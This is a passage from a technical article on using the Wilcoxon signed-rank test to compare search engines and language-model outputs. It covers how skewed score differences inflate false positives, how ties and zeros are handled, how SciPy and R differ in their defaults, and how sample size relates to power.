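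His simulations use invented distributions, and he claims only that they match real search data in skewness and heaviness of tails. So a real distribution with a skewness of 1 could give a rate above or below 45%. The 80/20 example, which has a skewness of 1.5, gives a rate of 74% with only 100 articles, much higher than the table would suggest.

### Simulations fitted to real systems

Two earlier studies started from the scores of real systems. Urbano, Lima and Hanjalic (2019), in *Statistical Significance Testing in Information Retrieval*, took pairs of search engines from TREC and fitted a two-part statistical model to each pair. One part described the distribution of each engine's scores, and the other described how the two engines' scores vary together from query to query. To make the averages equal, they gave both engines the same score distribution and left the second part unchanged.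 They then drew scores for new queries from the model and ran five tests on them. They simulated 1.67 million comparisons for each of five measures of search quality and each of three sample sizes (25, 50 and 100 queries).

The t-test and the sign-flip test kept their false positive rates at 5%. The Wilcoxon test rejected too often on most measures, and the problem grew with the number of queries. It did better on the share of relevant documents among the first ten results, where Urbano and colleagues note that differences are close to symmetric in practice. The Wilcoxon test had slightly more power than the t-test on some measures and slightly less on others.

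The follow-up in 2021 traced the excess errors to skewness. The simulation had chosen among 11 families of models for how two engines' scores vary together. Only one family, the best fit in 22% of cases, can produce skewed differences. When Urbano and colleagues separated the families, the Wilcoxon error rate for average precision, a measure of how high the relevant documents rank, was 15.2% in that family and near 5% in the rest. Most of the simulated data in 2019 had therefore been symmetric, including some whose originals were skewed. If anything, the 2019 study, which recommended dropping the Wilcoxon test, had understated the test's error rate.

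Test sets in search are traditionally small, often 50 queries. Ihemelandu and Ekstrand (2023), in *Inference at Scale*, applied the same method to much larger evaluations. One of their four datasets came from MS MARCO, a passage-ranking collection, with 63 systems and 6,980 queries. The other three came from film and video recommendation, with 58 systems each and between 943 and 32,509 users. They simulated equal systems at sample sizes from 25 to 20,000, with 10,000 repetitions per setting. The Wilcoxon test's false positive rate was close to the expected rate in small samples but rose as the samples grew, while the t-test's rate stayed close at every size.

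The main attraction of the Wilcoxon test is its power. In the same study, with 50 queries, the Wilcoxon and sign tests detected real differences more often than the t-test did on the measure that Ihemelandu and Ekstrand report. With large samples this advantage vanished, because every test detected even tiny differences. So on these data, the Wilcoxon test had a power advantage over the t-test only at sample sizes where its false positive rate was still tolerable.

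### Simulations that favour the test

Parapar, Losada and colleagues came to the opposite conclusion in *Using Score Distributions to Compare Statistical Significance Tests for Information Retrieval Evaluation* (2020). They modelled how each of 268 TREC search engines scored relevant and irrelevant documents on each query. To simulate a true null hypothesis, they generated two lists of results from the same engine's model and compared the lists over 10 to 50 queries. The Wilcoxon test rejected the null hypothesis close to 5% of the time, as it should, and the t-test rejected it less often. When they made one of the two engines better, the Wilcoxon and sign tests detected the improvement more often than the t-test. *Testing the tests* (Parapar, Losada and Barreiro, 2021) instead modelled where relevant documents appear in the ranking, and recommended the Wilcoxon test as the standard tool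 for comparing search engines.

Urbano suspects that the difference comes from how these studies simulate the null hypothesis. Two lists generated independently from one model are exchangeable, like the outputs of one summariser run twice. D is then exactly symmetric about zero on every query, so the Wilcoxon test's false-positive rate stays within its nominal level at any sample size. The simulations confirm that the test works when its assumption is true, but they cannot show what happens when two different engines have equal averages.

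Heavy tails in D probably explain the t-test's low rate and lower power. Some queries produce much more variable results than others, and mixing them gives D heavy tails. In Urbano's simulations, heavy tails push the t-test's rate slightly below 5% in small samples. They are also the classic case in which tests based on ranks have more power than tests based on averages.

Parapar and colleagues objected that the 2019 study favoured the t-test by simulating scores from standard families of distributions, one of which the t-test assumes. Urbano and colleagues replied in 2021 that many of the fitted distributions came from smoothing the observed scores and belonged to no standard family, and that the t-test did equally well with those. This seems to settle the point about score distributions, but the two groups disagree more deeply about what a simulation should vary. Parapar and colleagues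 generate new results for the same queries, while Urbano and colleagues generate new queries for the same engines, arguing that researchers want to know how two given engines compare on queries they have not seen. The second approach better suits the developer with 200 articles, who wants to know about all the other articles.

Some evidence for the Wilcoxon test does not depend on exchangeable simulations. Otero, Parapar and Barreiro (2025), in *Towards Reliable Testing for Multiple Information Retrieval System Comparisons*, studied experiments that compare several search engines at once. In part of the study, they treated real engines' averages over hundreds of queries as the truth and checked how well tests on small subsets of the queries recovered it. The Wilcoxon test, corrected for the number of comparisons, detected the most true differences. This is compatible with Urbano's table,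 where the Wilcoxon test's false positive rate is only 6.1% at 50 queries and a typical skewness of 0.5. With small test sets and mild skewness, the choice between the two tests matters little for false positives, and the Wilcoxon test's extra power may be worth having.

### Is it really a false positive?

All the error rates above count a rejection as a mistake if the two averages are equal. Someone defending the Wilcoxon test can reply that its null hypothesis is symmetry about zero, not equal averages. In the 80/20 example that hypothesis is false, so rejecting it is correct, and A is better on a typical article. On this view, Urbano's 45% is the test's power to detect a real asymmetry, and a rejection is an error only if the researcher's claim is about averages.

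This is correct, and Urbano more or less grants it when he describes the null hypothesis as having two parts, equal means and a symmetric distribution. But the claim usually is about means. A typical paper prints a table of average scores, some marked with asterisks, and a reader will take an asterisk to mean that the higher average is probably not due to chance. A Wilcoxon p-value does not support that reading unless D is roughly symmetric under the null hypothesis.

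If the researcher only wants to know whether two systems are interchangeable, the test can miss real differences. It responds to asymmetry only as far as the asymmetry moves $P(D_1 + D_2 > 0)$ away from one half. Skewness can produce a significant result when the means are equal, and it can also hide a difference in means. Suppose A wins 70 of 100 articles by 1 point and loses 30 by 4. The systems clearly behave differently, and B is ahead by half a point on average. The t-test detects this difference in means (p = 0.03), but the Wilcoxon test gives p = 0.89 because A's many small wins and B's fewer large ones have nearly equal rank sums.

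Also, hardly anyone believes that two models are interchangeable to begin with. *Time for a Change* (Benavoli, Corani and colleagues, 2016) argues that no two classifiers have exactly the same accuracy, so a null hypothesis of no difference is practically always false and enough data will reject it. The argument is even stronger against exact symmetry, which requires wins and losses of every size to balance. But a developer who has rewritten a summariser's code to make it faster, for example, and expects the summaries to be the same in quality and in kind, has a good reason to test whether the two versions are interchangeable. A rejection is then useful whatever the average scores are.

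Without any assumption of symmetry, a significant result supports roughly the claim that A's combined score on two randomly drawn articles is more likely than not to beat B's. This claim is coherent, but few developers would choose it as their goal.

### How skewed are scores for generated text?

The measurements of skewness and the simulations fitted to real systems come from search and recommendation. There seems to be no comparable survey for ROUGE, BERTScore or judges' ratings, so the typical skewness of the differences between two summarisers is unknown. *Does a Large Language Model Really Speak in Human-Like Language?* (2025) nevertheless allows for skewness by comparing texts with a t-test corrected for it.

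Others rely on the Wilcoxon test for protection it does not give. *Can AI-Generated Persuasion Be Detected?* calls the test "robust to outliers and skewed distributions". The claim about outliers is fair, but the claim about skewed distributions is wrong if the question is about means and the paired differences are skewed. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026), which compares summaries by people and by language models, chose the test because the differences need not be normal. It also pools the scores from five datasets before testing, which increases n and would make any asymmetry more likely to produce a significant result. The findings of both studies may still be right, because a large enough difference will be significant under any test.

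The risk from lopsided differences depends on the type of score. With pass/fail scores there is no risk, because every win and loss has the same size. If the mean difference is zero, wins and losses are equally common, so the distribution is symmetric. Ratings from 1 to 5 are almost as safe when most differences are -1, 0 or 1, but a few losses of 3 or 4 points on botched summaries can make the distribution lopsided. The risk is highest with ROUGE and BERTScore, whose differences can have a long tail on one side.

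The developer can measure the skewness directly:

$$\text{skewness} = \frac{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(D_i - \bar{D})^3}{\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(D_i - \bar{D})^2\right)^{3/2}}.$$

If D were normal, the skewness of a sample of 200 articles would fall within about 0.34 of zero 95% of the time. A skewness of 1 is therefore hard to attribute to chance, unless D has heavy tails on both sides. A few extreme articles can then make the sample skewed even though the population is symmetric. A plot of the differences will usually show which articles are responsible for the skew, and reading their summaries will often reveal why.

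A value near zero is weaker evidence, since the failures that cause skewness may be too rare to appear in the sample. If A botches one summary in 500, it has about a two-in-three chance of botching none in a set of 200 articles.

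## What happens when many scores are tied?

In the eight-article example, the differences had eight distinct sizes and none was zero. The usual theory assumes that D is continuous, meaning it can take any value in a range, so zeros and ties practically never occur. Rubric grades and pass/fail scores take too few values for this assumption to hold, and two identical summaries normally get the same score.

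The null hypothesis can still hold when many scores are tied, because a distribution of differences can put 60% of its weight on zero and still be symmetric about zero. Ties cause trouble in the ranking, because differences of equal absolute value have no natural order and a difference of zero has no sign to attach to its rank.

### Average ranks for ties

Suppose an LLM judge grades summaries of 20 articles by systems A and B on a scale of 1 to 5. The two systems get the same grade on 12 articles. A scores 1 point higher on six, 2 points higher on one, and 1 point lower on one.

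Wilcoxon's 1945 paper did not deal with zeros, but he later recommended dropping them, which leaves eight differences here. Seven of these have size 1 and would occupy ranks 1 to 7, so each gets the average of those ranks, 4. The 2-point win gets rank 8. In general, if t differences share a size and m are smaller, each of the t gets rank m + (t+1)/2. The rank sums are

$$W^+ = 6 \times 4 + 8 = 32, \qquad W^- = 4.$$

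Breaking the ties arbitrarily would be a mistake, because the p-value would then depend on something irrelevant, such as the order of the articles in a file. A's only loss could get any rank from 1 to 7, and the two-sided p-value would be 0.016 at rank 1 and 0.148 at rank 7.

The coin-tossing argument still works with average ranks, because under the null hypothesis all 256 sign patterns of the observed ranks (seven 4s and an 8) are equally likely. Eight patterns give a W- of 4 or less: the one with no minus signs, and the seven whose only minus sign is on a 4. The exact two-sided p-value is therefore 16/256, or 0.0625. The printed table for eight untied ranks would give 14/256, or 0.055, which is wrong for these data because it counts sign patterns of the ranks 1 to 8.

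The earlier shortcut for counting patterns needs only a small change. Each observed rank r contributes a factor (1 + x^r), so the product here is

$$(1+x^4)^7(1+x^8) = 1 + 7x^4 + 22x^8 + \dots$$

and the first two coefficients add up to the eight patterns. When an average rank ends in a half, doubling all the ranks makes them whole numbers again. An exact p-value for a few hundred rubric grades therefore takes a computer very little time.

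Average ranks can make the evidence for a positive difference look stronger than it would under any way of breaking the ties, as John Pratt described in 1959 in *Remarks on Zeros and Ties in the Wilcoxon Signed Rank Procedures*. For example, suppose the differences are 1, 1, 1, 1, 2, 3 and -4. However the tie is broken, the four 1s get ranks 1 to 4 and -4 gets rank 7, so W- is 7 and the one-sided p-value is 19/128, or 0.15. With average ranks, W- is still 7, but the p-value is 14/128, or 0.11. Both p-values are correct for their own set of ranks, so this is more an inconvenience than an error.

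### Why the normal approximation misses

Under the null hypothesis, a difference with rank R adds R²/4 to the variance of W+. Averaging t consecutive ranks leaves their sum unchanged but lowers the sum of their squares by (t³ - t)/12. The variance therefore falls by a quarter of that for each group of ties:

$$\mathrm{Var}(W^+) = \frac{n(n+1)(2n+1)}{24} - \sum \frac{t^3 - t}{48}.$$

Here n is the number of nonzero differences. In the rubric example, the variance before correcting for ties is 51, and the group of seven tied absolute differences reduces it by 336/48 = 7, to 44. The mean is still 18, so z = (32 - 18)/√44 = 2.11 and p is about 0.035. The exact p-value was 0.0625, so A's lead is significant at the usual threshold of 0.05 under the approximation but not under the exact test.

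The normal approximation is inaccurate here because W+ can take only a few values. Both observed ranks are multiples of 4, so W+ must be 0, 4, 8 and so on up to 36, while the normal curve is continuous. The tie correction doesn't contribute to the error, since it gives the exact variance, 44. The standard continuity correction of 0.5 is meant for sums that are 1 apart, and it only raises p to 0.042. A correction of 2, half the actual gap, gives z = 12/√44 = 1.81 and p = 0.07, much closer to the exact p-value.

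### What to do with the zeros

Pratt proposed ranking the zeros along with the other differences, then leaving their ranks out of W+ and W-. The 12 zeros take ranks 1 to 12, the seven 1-point differences share ranks 13 to 19 and get 16 each, and the 2-point win gets 20.

Another option is to split the zeros' ranks evenly between the two sums. The 12 ranks add up to 78, so W+ and W- are each 39 higher than under Pratt's method. Janez Demšar's 2006 guide to comparing classifiers introduced a version of this to machine learning. That version discards one zero if the number of zeros is odd, a rule that jpcbertoldo (2023) implemented and compared with other methods in a code note on GitHub.

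| Treatment of zeros | Rank of a 1-point difference | Rank of the 2-point win | W+ | W- | Exact p | Approximate p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop before ranking | 4 | 8 | 32 | 4 | 0.0625 | 0.035 |
| Drop after ranking (Pratt) | 16 | 20 | 116 | 16 | 0.0625 | 0.033 |
| Split between the sums | 16 | 20 | 155 | 55 | 0.0625 | 0.054 |

Under each treatment, the same eight sign patterns are at least as lopsided as the data, so the exact p-values agree. Splitting gives a higher approximate p-value because the usual formula treats the zeros as if their signs could vary by chance. This raises the variance from 548 to about 675, even though a zero always adds the same fixed amount to both sums.

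Pratt's objection to dropping zeros first was that it can reward a system for doing worse. His example had 13 observations, but ten articles are enough to show the effect at the 0.05 threshold. Suppose the differences in ROUGE points are

0, 2, 4, 6, 8, 10, -12, 14, 16, 18.

With the zero dropped, the loss of 12 points has rank 6 out of nine, and the exact two-sided p-value is 28/512, or 0.055. Now suppose A had scored half a point lower on every article. The zero becomes -0.5 and takes rank 1, and the large loss moves up to rank 7. W- rises to 8, but there are now ten differences and 1,024 sign patterns, so lowering A's scores reduces p to 50/1024, or 0.049, which makes A's lead significant at the 0.05 level.

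Under Pratt's method, the original scores give p = 22/512, or 0.043. Lowering A's scores raises p to 0.049, so the evidence for A weakens, as it should. Pratt proved that, with his method, raising D on some prompts can never make a significant lead for A insignificant, as long as there are no ties among the nonzero differences.

In 1973, W. J. Conover compared Pratt's method with dropping the zeros first and found that each is more powerful in some cases. Pratt's method does better when all the possible differences are equally likely under the null hypothesis and a real effect makes their probabilities rise or fall linearly from the lowest value to the highest. Dropping the zeros first does better when the differences follow a binomial distribution centred at zero, in which small differences are much more common than large ones.

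The reason is easiest to see when D runs from -2 to 2. In both of Conover's cases, the odds that a difference favours the better system grow with its size, so that a 2-point difference should ideally count twice as much as a 1-point difference. If all five values are equally common, Pratt's ranks give a ratio of exactly 2, while dropping the zeros first gives 3. If the five values have binomial probabilities of 1, 4, 6, 4 and 1 sixteenths, dropping the zeros gives 2.25, which is close to ideal, and Pratt's ranks give 1.5. In large samples, the better method needs only about 2% fewer prompts in either case, so power is a weak reason to prefer one method over the other.

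When many differences are zero, Pratt's method gives the nonzero differences nearly equal ranks. In the rubric example, it gives the 2-point win only 1.25 times the weight of a 1-point win, whereas dropping the zeros first gives it twice the weight. A developer who thinks a 2-point gap is far more serious than a 1-point gap may prefer to drop the zeros.

How to treat a zero difference also depends on why it occurred. When a judge with a five-point scale gives both summaries of an article a 4, one may well be slightly better, so it makes sense to rank that article below those with a visible difference. If the summaries are word-for-word identical, there is no hidden difference to rank. Either method is defensible if the developer chooses it before seeing the p-values.

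### Pass/fail scores

With pass/fail scores, the choice between dropping zeros and using Pratt's method makes no difference. Let b be the number of prompts that only A passes, and c the number that only B passes. Every nonzero difference has size 1, so after the zeros are dropped, the remaining differences all share the rank (b + c + 1)/2. W+ is b times that rank, so ranking adds no information to a count of wins.

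The exact test then asks how often b + c fair coin tosses would split at least as unevenly as b to c. This is the sign test. For paired yes/no data it is also called the exact McNemar test, after the psychologist Quinn McNemar, who published the large-sample version in 1947. That version follows from the Wilcoxon formulas too. The tie correction reduces the variance to (b + c)(b + c + 1)²/16, and the common rank cancels:

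$$z = \frac{\frac{b+c+1}{2}\left(b - \frac{b+c}{2}\right)}{\frac{b+c+1}{4}\sqrt{b+c}} = \frac{b-c}{\sqrt{b+c}}.$$

Pratt's method gives the differences a higher common rank, but that cancels in the same way.

Suppose models A and B each summarize the same 200 articles, and each summary passes or fails a check for factual errors. Only A's summary passes on 24 articles, and only B's passes on 12. The normal approximation gives z = 12/√36 = 2 and p = 0.046, while the exact test gives p = 0.065. The approximation can be poor even with 200 articles, because only the 36 on which the models differ count. The standard continuity correction hardly helps, since it shifts W+ by only 0.5 and the possible values of W+ are now 18.5 apart. Splitting the zeros with the ordinary variance formula is far worse, because the 164 zeros raise the variance so much that p becomes 0.15.

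*EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) applies the Wilcoxon test to indicators of this kind. Models write programs in five deliberately obscure languages, with 80 problems per language, and a problem counts as solved only if the program passes all six test cases. Most entries are therefore failures, so most differences between two ways of prompting the same model are zero.

The largest gain from adding three solved examples to the prompt was in the language Befunge-98, where GPT-5.4 solved 2 of the 80 problems without the examples and 7 with them. If the 7 include the original 2, only five problems are left to test, all of them wins, and the exact two-sided p-value is 2/32, or 0.0625. Any other overlap gives a higher p-value. So this gain cannot be significant at the 0.05 level by the exact test, but the uncorrected approximation could give a p-value as low as 0.025.

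### What SciPy and R do by default

The rubric example produces at least four different p-values in common software, all under the name of the Wilcoxon signed-rank test:

| Software and input | Calculation | p |
|---|---|---|
| SciPy, all 20 differences | approximation, no continuity correction | 0.035 |
| R before 4.6.0 | approximation with continuity correction | 0.042 |
| SciPy, `method='exact'` | exact table for untied ranks | 0.055 |
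| SciPy, 8 nonzero differences | all sign patterns of the observed ranks | 0.0625 |
| R 4.6.0 or later | all sign patterns of the observed ranks | 0.0625 |

SciPy drops zeros by default and offers Pratt's method and splitting as the options `pratt` and `zsplit`. Without zeros or ties, it computes an exact p-value for up to 50 differences and uses the normal approximation beyond that. With zeros or ties, it computes an exact p-value, by going through all the sign patterns, only if there are 13 differences or fewer. According to its source code, SciPy counts zeros towards this limit before dropping them. The 20 rubric differences are therefore too many for the exact calculation, but if the developer deletes the 12 zeros first, the same function with the same defaults returns an exact p-value of 0.0625.

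According to SciPy's documentation, `method='exact'` does not give exact p-values when the data contain zeros or ties, because it uses the distribution for untied ranks. Older versions of SciPy used that distribution by default for up to 50 differences, even with ties, as long as there were no zeros. The documented remedy is to pass a `PermutationMethod` object, which makes SciPy flip the signs of the actual data, using random sign patterns when there are too many to list.

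Until 2026, any tie made R's `wilcox.test` use the normal approximation, even when the user had set `exact=TRUE`, as Viechtbauer (2021) pointed out in *about a p-value < 2.2e-16* on the R mailing list. R printed a warning when this happened. The function can now perform exact inference with ties, according to R Project's *CHANGES IN R 4.6.0*. It does so by default for fewer than 50 values, according to its help page, R Core Team's *Wilcoxon Rank Sum and Signed Rank Tests*.

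The treatment of zeros changed at the same time, but only in the exact calculation, which follows Pratt in R 4.6. The approximation still drops zeros before ranking, so the same command treats zeros differently with 49 rubric differences than with 50. According to R Core Team's help page, the approximation will also follow Pratt from version 4.7.0.

Rerunning an old analysis can therefore change both the rank sum V and the p-value. In *check results fuzzyRankTests*, an automated log for an R package, one dataset with zeros and ties went from V = 66.5 and p = 0.034 to V = 102 and p = 0.037. V rose because the zeros now raise the ranks of the nonzero differences.

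Other programs use different rules. JMP's *wilcoxon signed rank test*, a help page for a commercial statistics program, describes Pratt's method for zeros, exact p-values for up to 20 observations, and an approximation based on Student's t distribution above that. If a paper reports only "Wilcoxon signed-rank test, p = 0.04", readers therefore can't tell which calculation produced the number. When there are many zeros and ties, they also need to know the software version, the treatment of zeros, and whether the p-value is exact.

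Rounding errors can also break ties. Computers store most decimal fractions inexactly, so 0.825 - 0.775 and 0.375 - 0.325 come out slightly different, although both should equal 0.05. SciPy then gives them different ranks. In an example with four pairs from SciPy's documentation, this changes the one-sided p-value from 0.5 to 0.5625. Whole-number grades don't have this problem, but averages of three judges' grades may. In a set like the rubric example, the rounding errors would break the ties arbitrarily, which leads to the wide range of p-values described above. SciPy recommends computing the differences first and rounding them before the test. In May 2026, the R Project (2026) changed the default in R's development version so that it compares differences to seven significant digits and treats near-zeros as zeros.

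### Eight prompts out of 20, or out of 2,000

Suppose the developer extends the rubric test to 2,000 articles and the judge gives equal grades on 1,992 of them. The other eight have the same differences as before: six wins by 1 point, one by 2, and one loss by 1. With the zeros dropped, the test uses the same eight differences, so the exact p-value is still 0.0625. But A's average lead has fallen from 0.35 points to 0.0035.

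Pratt's method gives the same exact p-value here, because the extra zeros raise all eight ranks without changing which sign patterns are at least as lopsided as the observed one. The t-test uses every article, but its p-value also barely changes, from 0.031 with 20 articles to 0.035 with 2,000. The mean difference shrinks by a factor of 100, but the standard error shrinks by almost as much.

This behavior is reasonable for a test of direction, because an article on which both systems get the same grade is no evidence about which is better. But ties are good evidence about how often the choice of system matters. A newsroom deciding whether to pay more for A would want to know whether the grades differ on 40% of its articles, as in the first test set, or on 0.4%, as in the second. The developer can show this by printing the numbers of wins, losses and zeros next to the p-value: 7, 1 and 12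 for the first test set, and 7, 1 and 1,992 for the second.

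## How few examples are too few?

A test set of 200 articles is practical when a program computes the scores. When specialists have to write the prompts or grade the answers, developers often use far fewer. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) gives several examples. AIME, a mathematics competition that developers use as a benchmark, has 15 problems. FrontierMath has about 300 problems in 23 categories, some of which have fewer than three problems. CUAD, a set of 510 annotated contracts, cost an estimated $2 million to make.

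### The smallest possible p-value

A's best possible result is to win on every article. Only one of the 2ⁿ sign patterns is that favourable to A, and only one is that favourable to B. Without zeros or ties, the smallest two-sided p-value is therefore

$$p_{\min} = \frac{2}{2^n}.$$

| Articles | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest p-value | 0.125 | 0.0625 | 0.031 | 0.016 | 0.0078 | 0.0039 | 0.0020 |

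With five articles, the exact test cannot reach the 0.05 threshold, even if A wins all five by 30 points. Six are enough only if A wins all of them. With seven, A can lose one if that loss has rank 1 or 2.

Ties don't change this limit, because there is still only one pattern in which A wins on every article. Zeros do change it, because n counts only the nonzero differences and can be much smaller than the number of articles.

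The limit is stricter when a developer makes several comparisons. Five summarisers form ten pairs, and each of the ten tests at the 0.05 level could produce a false positive. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.005 here. Eight wins out of eight give p = 0.0078, so a pair of summarisers needs at least nine nonzero differences for a significant result to be possible. In the earlier rubric example, 12 of the 20 articles had a difference of zero, so the result could not have passed this threshold even if A had won the other eight.

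An approximate p-value can be lower than the smallest exact p-value possible with the same number of nonzero differences. For example, if one model wins on five articles by different amounts and never loses, the normal approximation without a continuity correction gives p = 0.043. SciPy returns this value by default if the set has 20 articles and the models tie on the other 15.

### Possible is not the same as likely

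With six articles, a significant result is possible, but the test will usually miss even a large advantage. Suppose A is better on 80% of all articles. The chance that it wins all six in the test set is 0.8⁶, or 26%, so the test misses this advantage about three times in four. For 80% power, A would have to be better on about 96% of all articles. With nine articles and the threshold of 0.005, the power for an 80% win rate is only 13%.

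To choose a sensible number of articles, the developer has to say how large a difference the test should be able to detect. In 1987 the statistician Gottfried Noether published a formula for this. It expresses the difference as p = P(D₁ + D₂ > 0), the probability that A comes out ahead on two randomly drawn articles combined. (This p is not a p-value.)

The formula follows from the mean and variance of W+. For large n, the expected value of W+ is about n²p/2, compared with n²/4 under the null hypothesis, and its standard deviation is about √(n³/12). A's expected lead, measured in standard deviations, is therefore

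$$\frac{\frac{n^2}{2}\left(p-\frac12\right)}{\sqrt{n^3/12}} = \sqrt{3n}\left(p-\tfrac12\right).$$

A result is significant at the 0.05 level if it lies more than 1.96 standard deviations from the null value. For that to happen 80% of the time, the expected result has to lie another 0.84 standard deviations beyond the threshold. In general, these two numbers are $z_{\alpha/2}$ and $z_\beta$, where α is the significance threshold and β is the accepted chance of missing the difference. Setting the expected lead equal to their sum and solving for n gives

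$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha/2} + z_\beta)^2}{3\left(p - \frac12\right)^2}.$$

The table shows the number of articles needed for 80% power at the 0.05 level. The other columns assume that D is normally distributed, which lets us express p in more familiar terms and compare the Wilcoxon test with the t-test.

| p | A's lead, in standard deviations of D | Articles on which A is better | Wilcoxon, by Noether's formula | t-test |
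|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.09 | 54% | 1,047 | 997 |
| 0.6 | 0.18 | 57% | 262 | 247 |
| 0.7 | 0.37 | 64% | 66 | 60 |
| 0.8 | 0.60 | 72% | 30 | 25 |

Halving the distance between p and one half quadruples the number of articles needed. The developer's 200 articles are plenty if A is better on 64% of articles, but not quite enough if A is better on 57%.

Noether's formula is an approximation that uses the standard deviation W+ has under the null hypothesis. The actual standard deviation is smaller when A wins most articles, so 26 or 27 articles would probably be enough in the bottom row. *Exact Power of the Rank-Sum Test for a Continuous Variable* (2019) compared Noether's version for unpaired data with the test's actual power and found errors in both directions, depending on the effect and sample sizes.

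The formula also assumes that there are no zeros or ties. For pass/fail scores, p becomes A's share of the articles on which only one system passes, and the 3 in the formula becomes a 4. In the earlier factual-error example, only A passed on 24 of the 200 articles and only B on 12, so A's share was two thirds. If that is the true share, the test needs about 71 articles on which only one system passes for 80% power. Such articles made up 18% of the test set, so the developer would need about 390 articles in total.

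For other kinds of scores, simulation is more reliable than a formula. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) describes the procedure. The developer chooses a plausible distribution for D, draws n differences from it, runs the planned test, and records whether the result is significant and in the right direction. After a few thousand repetitions, the share of such results is the estimated power. This works for any pattern of zeros, ties and skew, but the estimate's accuracy depends on the assumed distribution, so Card and colleagues recommend trying a range of assumptions.

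### What ranks cost, and when they pay

In the table, the t-test needs slightly fewer articles than the Wilcoxon test. The relative efficiency of two tests is the ratio of the sample sizes they need for the same power. For normal differences, the Wilcoxon test's efficiency relative to the t-test is 3/π, or about 0.955, as given earlier.

For any symmetric distribution of D that shifts away from zero without changing shape, the efficiency is

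$$e = 12\,\sigma^2\left(\int f(x)^2\,dx\right)^2,$$

where σ² is the variance of D and f is its density, the curve that shows how common each value is. The integral is large when most differences lie close together. A few extreme differences barely lower it but greatly increase σ², so heavy tails favour the Wilcoxon test. van Doorn, Ly and colleagues (2017), in *Bayesian Latent-Normal Inference for the Rank Sum Test*, give values for the rank-sum test, which has the same efficiency for these distributions. It is 1.097 for the logistic distribution, whose tails are slightly heavier than normal, and 1.5 for the Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak and much heavier tails. With Laplace differences, the t-test needs 150 articles to match the Wilcoxon test's 100.

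Joseph Hodges and Erich Lehmann proved in 1956 that the Wilcoxon test's efficiency relative to the t-test never falls below 0.864 and has no upper limit. The worst case is a density shaped like an upside-down parabola, which has no tails. So compared with the t-test, the Wilcoxon test can waste at most about 14% of the articles, and it can save far more than that. This is the best argument for the test, but it assumes that the paired differences are distributed symmetrically.

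With five articles, a two-sided Wilcoxon test cannot reject the null hypothesis at the 0.05 level, but a t-test can.

The sample size for the t-test is easier to calculate, and a developer can divide it by the efficiency to get the sample size for the Wilcoxon test. Zhu, Mak and colleagues (2020) built *NLPStatTest*, a tool that computes the t-test sample size from the expected mean and standard deviation of the differences. If A's true lead is 1 ROUGE point and the standard deviation of D is 5 points, the t-test needs about 198 articles for 80% power. Dividing by 0.955 gives about 208 for the Wilcoxon test.

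### Simulations with 20 to 100 items

Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, tested these methods on small evaluations. The paper accompanies evalstats, a Python package that chooses a statistical method for the user and can correct for the errors of LLM judges. Arawjo simulated three kinds of scores: pass/fail, continuous scores from 0 to 1, and ratings from 1 to 5. The continuous scores had 14 different distributions, including flat, strongly skewed and U-shaped ones, and some in which 70% of the scores were exactly 0 or 1. The ratings had 13 distributions, some crowded at one end of the scale and others split between the two ends.

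For each distribution, Arawjo varied how closely the two systems' scores agreed and set the true lead to zero, 0.2 or 0.4 standard deviations of the scores. Arawjo simulated 300 test sets for each combination. The table gives the percentage of results that were significant at the 0.05 level, first with no true difference (the false positive rate) and then with one (power).

| Test | Continuous: false positives | Continuous: power | Ratings: false positives | Ratings: power | Pass/fail: false positives | Pass/fail: power |
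|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilcoxon | 4.8 | 53.7 | 4.1 | 47.2 | 2.7 | 35.4 |
| Paired t-test | 4.9 | 54.2 | 4.7 | 49.2 | 2.8 | 36.9 |
| Permutation (sign-flip) | 4.8 | 54.1 | 2.7 | 43.2 | 1.0 | 28.4 |
| Sign test | 3.2 | 43.9 | 2.5 | 40.8 | 1.0 | 28.4 |
| Bootstrap | 6.6 | 58.1 | 5.7 | 51.5 | 2.9 | 37.0 |

The Wilcoxon test and the t-test have almost the same power on continuous scores, and the t-test has slightly more on ratings. This roughly matches the efficiency figures, since scores between 0 and 1 cannot have very heavy tails. The sign test has about ten percentage points less power on continuous scores.

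The bootstrap, which resamples the test set many times to see how much the average difference varies, appears to have the most power. Some of that power comes from rejecting the null hypothesis too easily. On continuous scores, its false positive rate was 7.0% with 20 items and 5.5% with 100.

On pass/fail scores, an exact Wilcoxon test would give the same figures as the permutation and sign tests. Arawjo's Wilcoxon figures are higher, and the extra seven points of power presumably come from the software's use of the normal approximation, not from the ranks.

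The powers are averages over many settings and do not apply to any particular test set. They also seem to include sample sizes other than those Arawjo reports separately, which run from 20 to 100. For ratings, the Wilcoxon test's false positive rate was between 4.5% and 4.9% at each of those sizes, so the overall rate of 4.1% must include other sizes, probably smaller ones.

Arawjo also drew small test sets from real benchmark results, including ROUGE scores for news summaries. On continuous scores, the Wilcoxon test had a false positive rate of 4.6% and a power of 69.6%, compared with 4.7% and 72.9% for the t-test. On pass/fail scores, the figures were 3.8% and 34.5% for Wilcoxon, and 4.2% and 35.9% for the t-test. Arawjo gives no real-data figures for ratings because he struggled to find large benchmarks that use them.

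These false positive rates are reassuring only if the differences are symmetric. To create real data with no true difference, Arawjo randomly swapped A's and B's scores on each item. This guarantees symmetry, so the false positives that Urbano found with skewed differences could not occur.

The simulated data probably have the same limitation. When the true lead is zero, both systems' scores come from the same distribution, and the paper describes nothing that would treat A and B differently. Equal score distributions do not guarantee symmetric differences, and the paper does not state that the differences are symmetric. But the Wilcoxon test's false positive rate on continuous scores stayed between 4.8% and 5.1% from 20 items to 100, and it should have risen if the differences were substantially skewed.

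Arawjo recommends the Wilcoxon test for continuous scores and ratings, partly because it "makes no parametric assumptions". The simulations support this recommendation for two systems whose score differences are symmetric when neither is better on average. They don't show what happens when one system is usually slightly better than the other but occasionally much worse.

The package reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items. Arawjo describes this cutoff as loosely based on the simulations, in which it was hardest to control false positives without losing power at about that size. The cutoff is a reasonable convention, but the Wilcoxon test does not change abruptly at 15. If the differences are normal, 15 articles give 80% power only for a lead of about 0.8 standard deviations, meaning A is better on nearly four articles in five.

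### Normal approximations in small test sets

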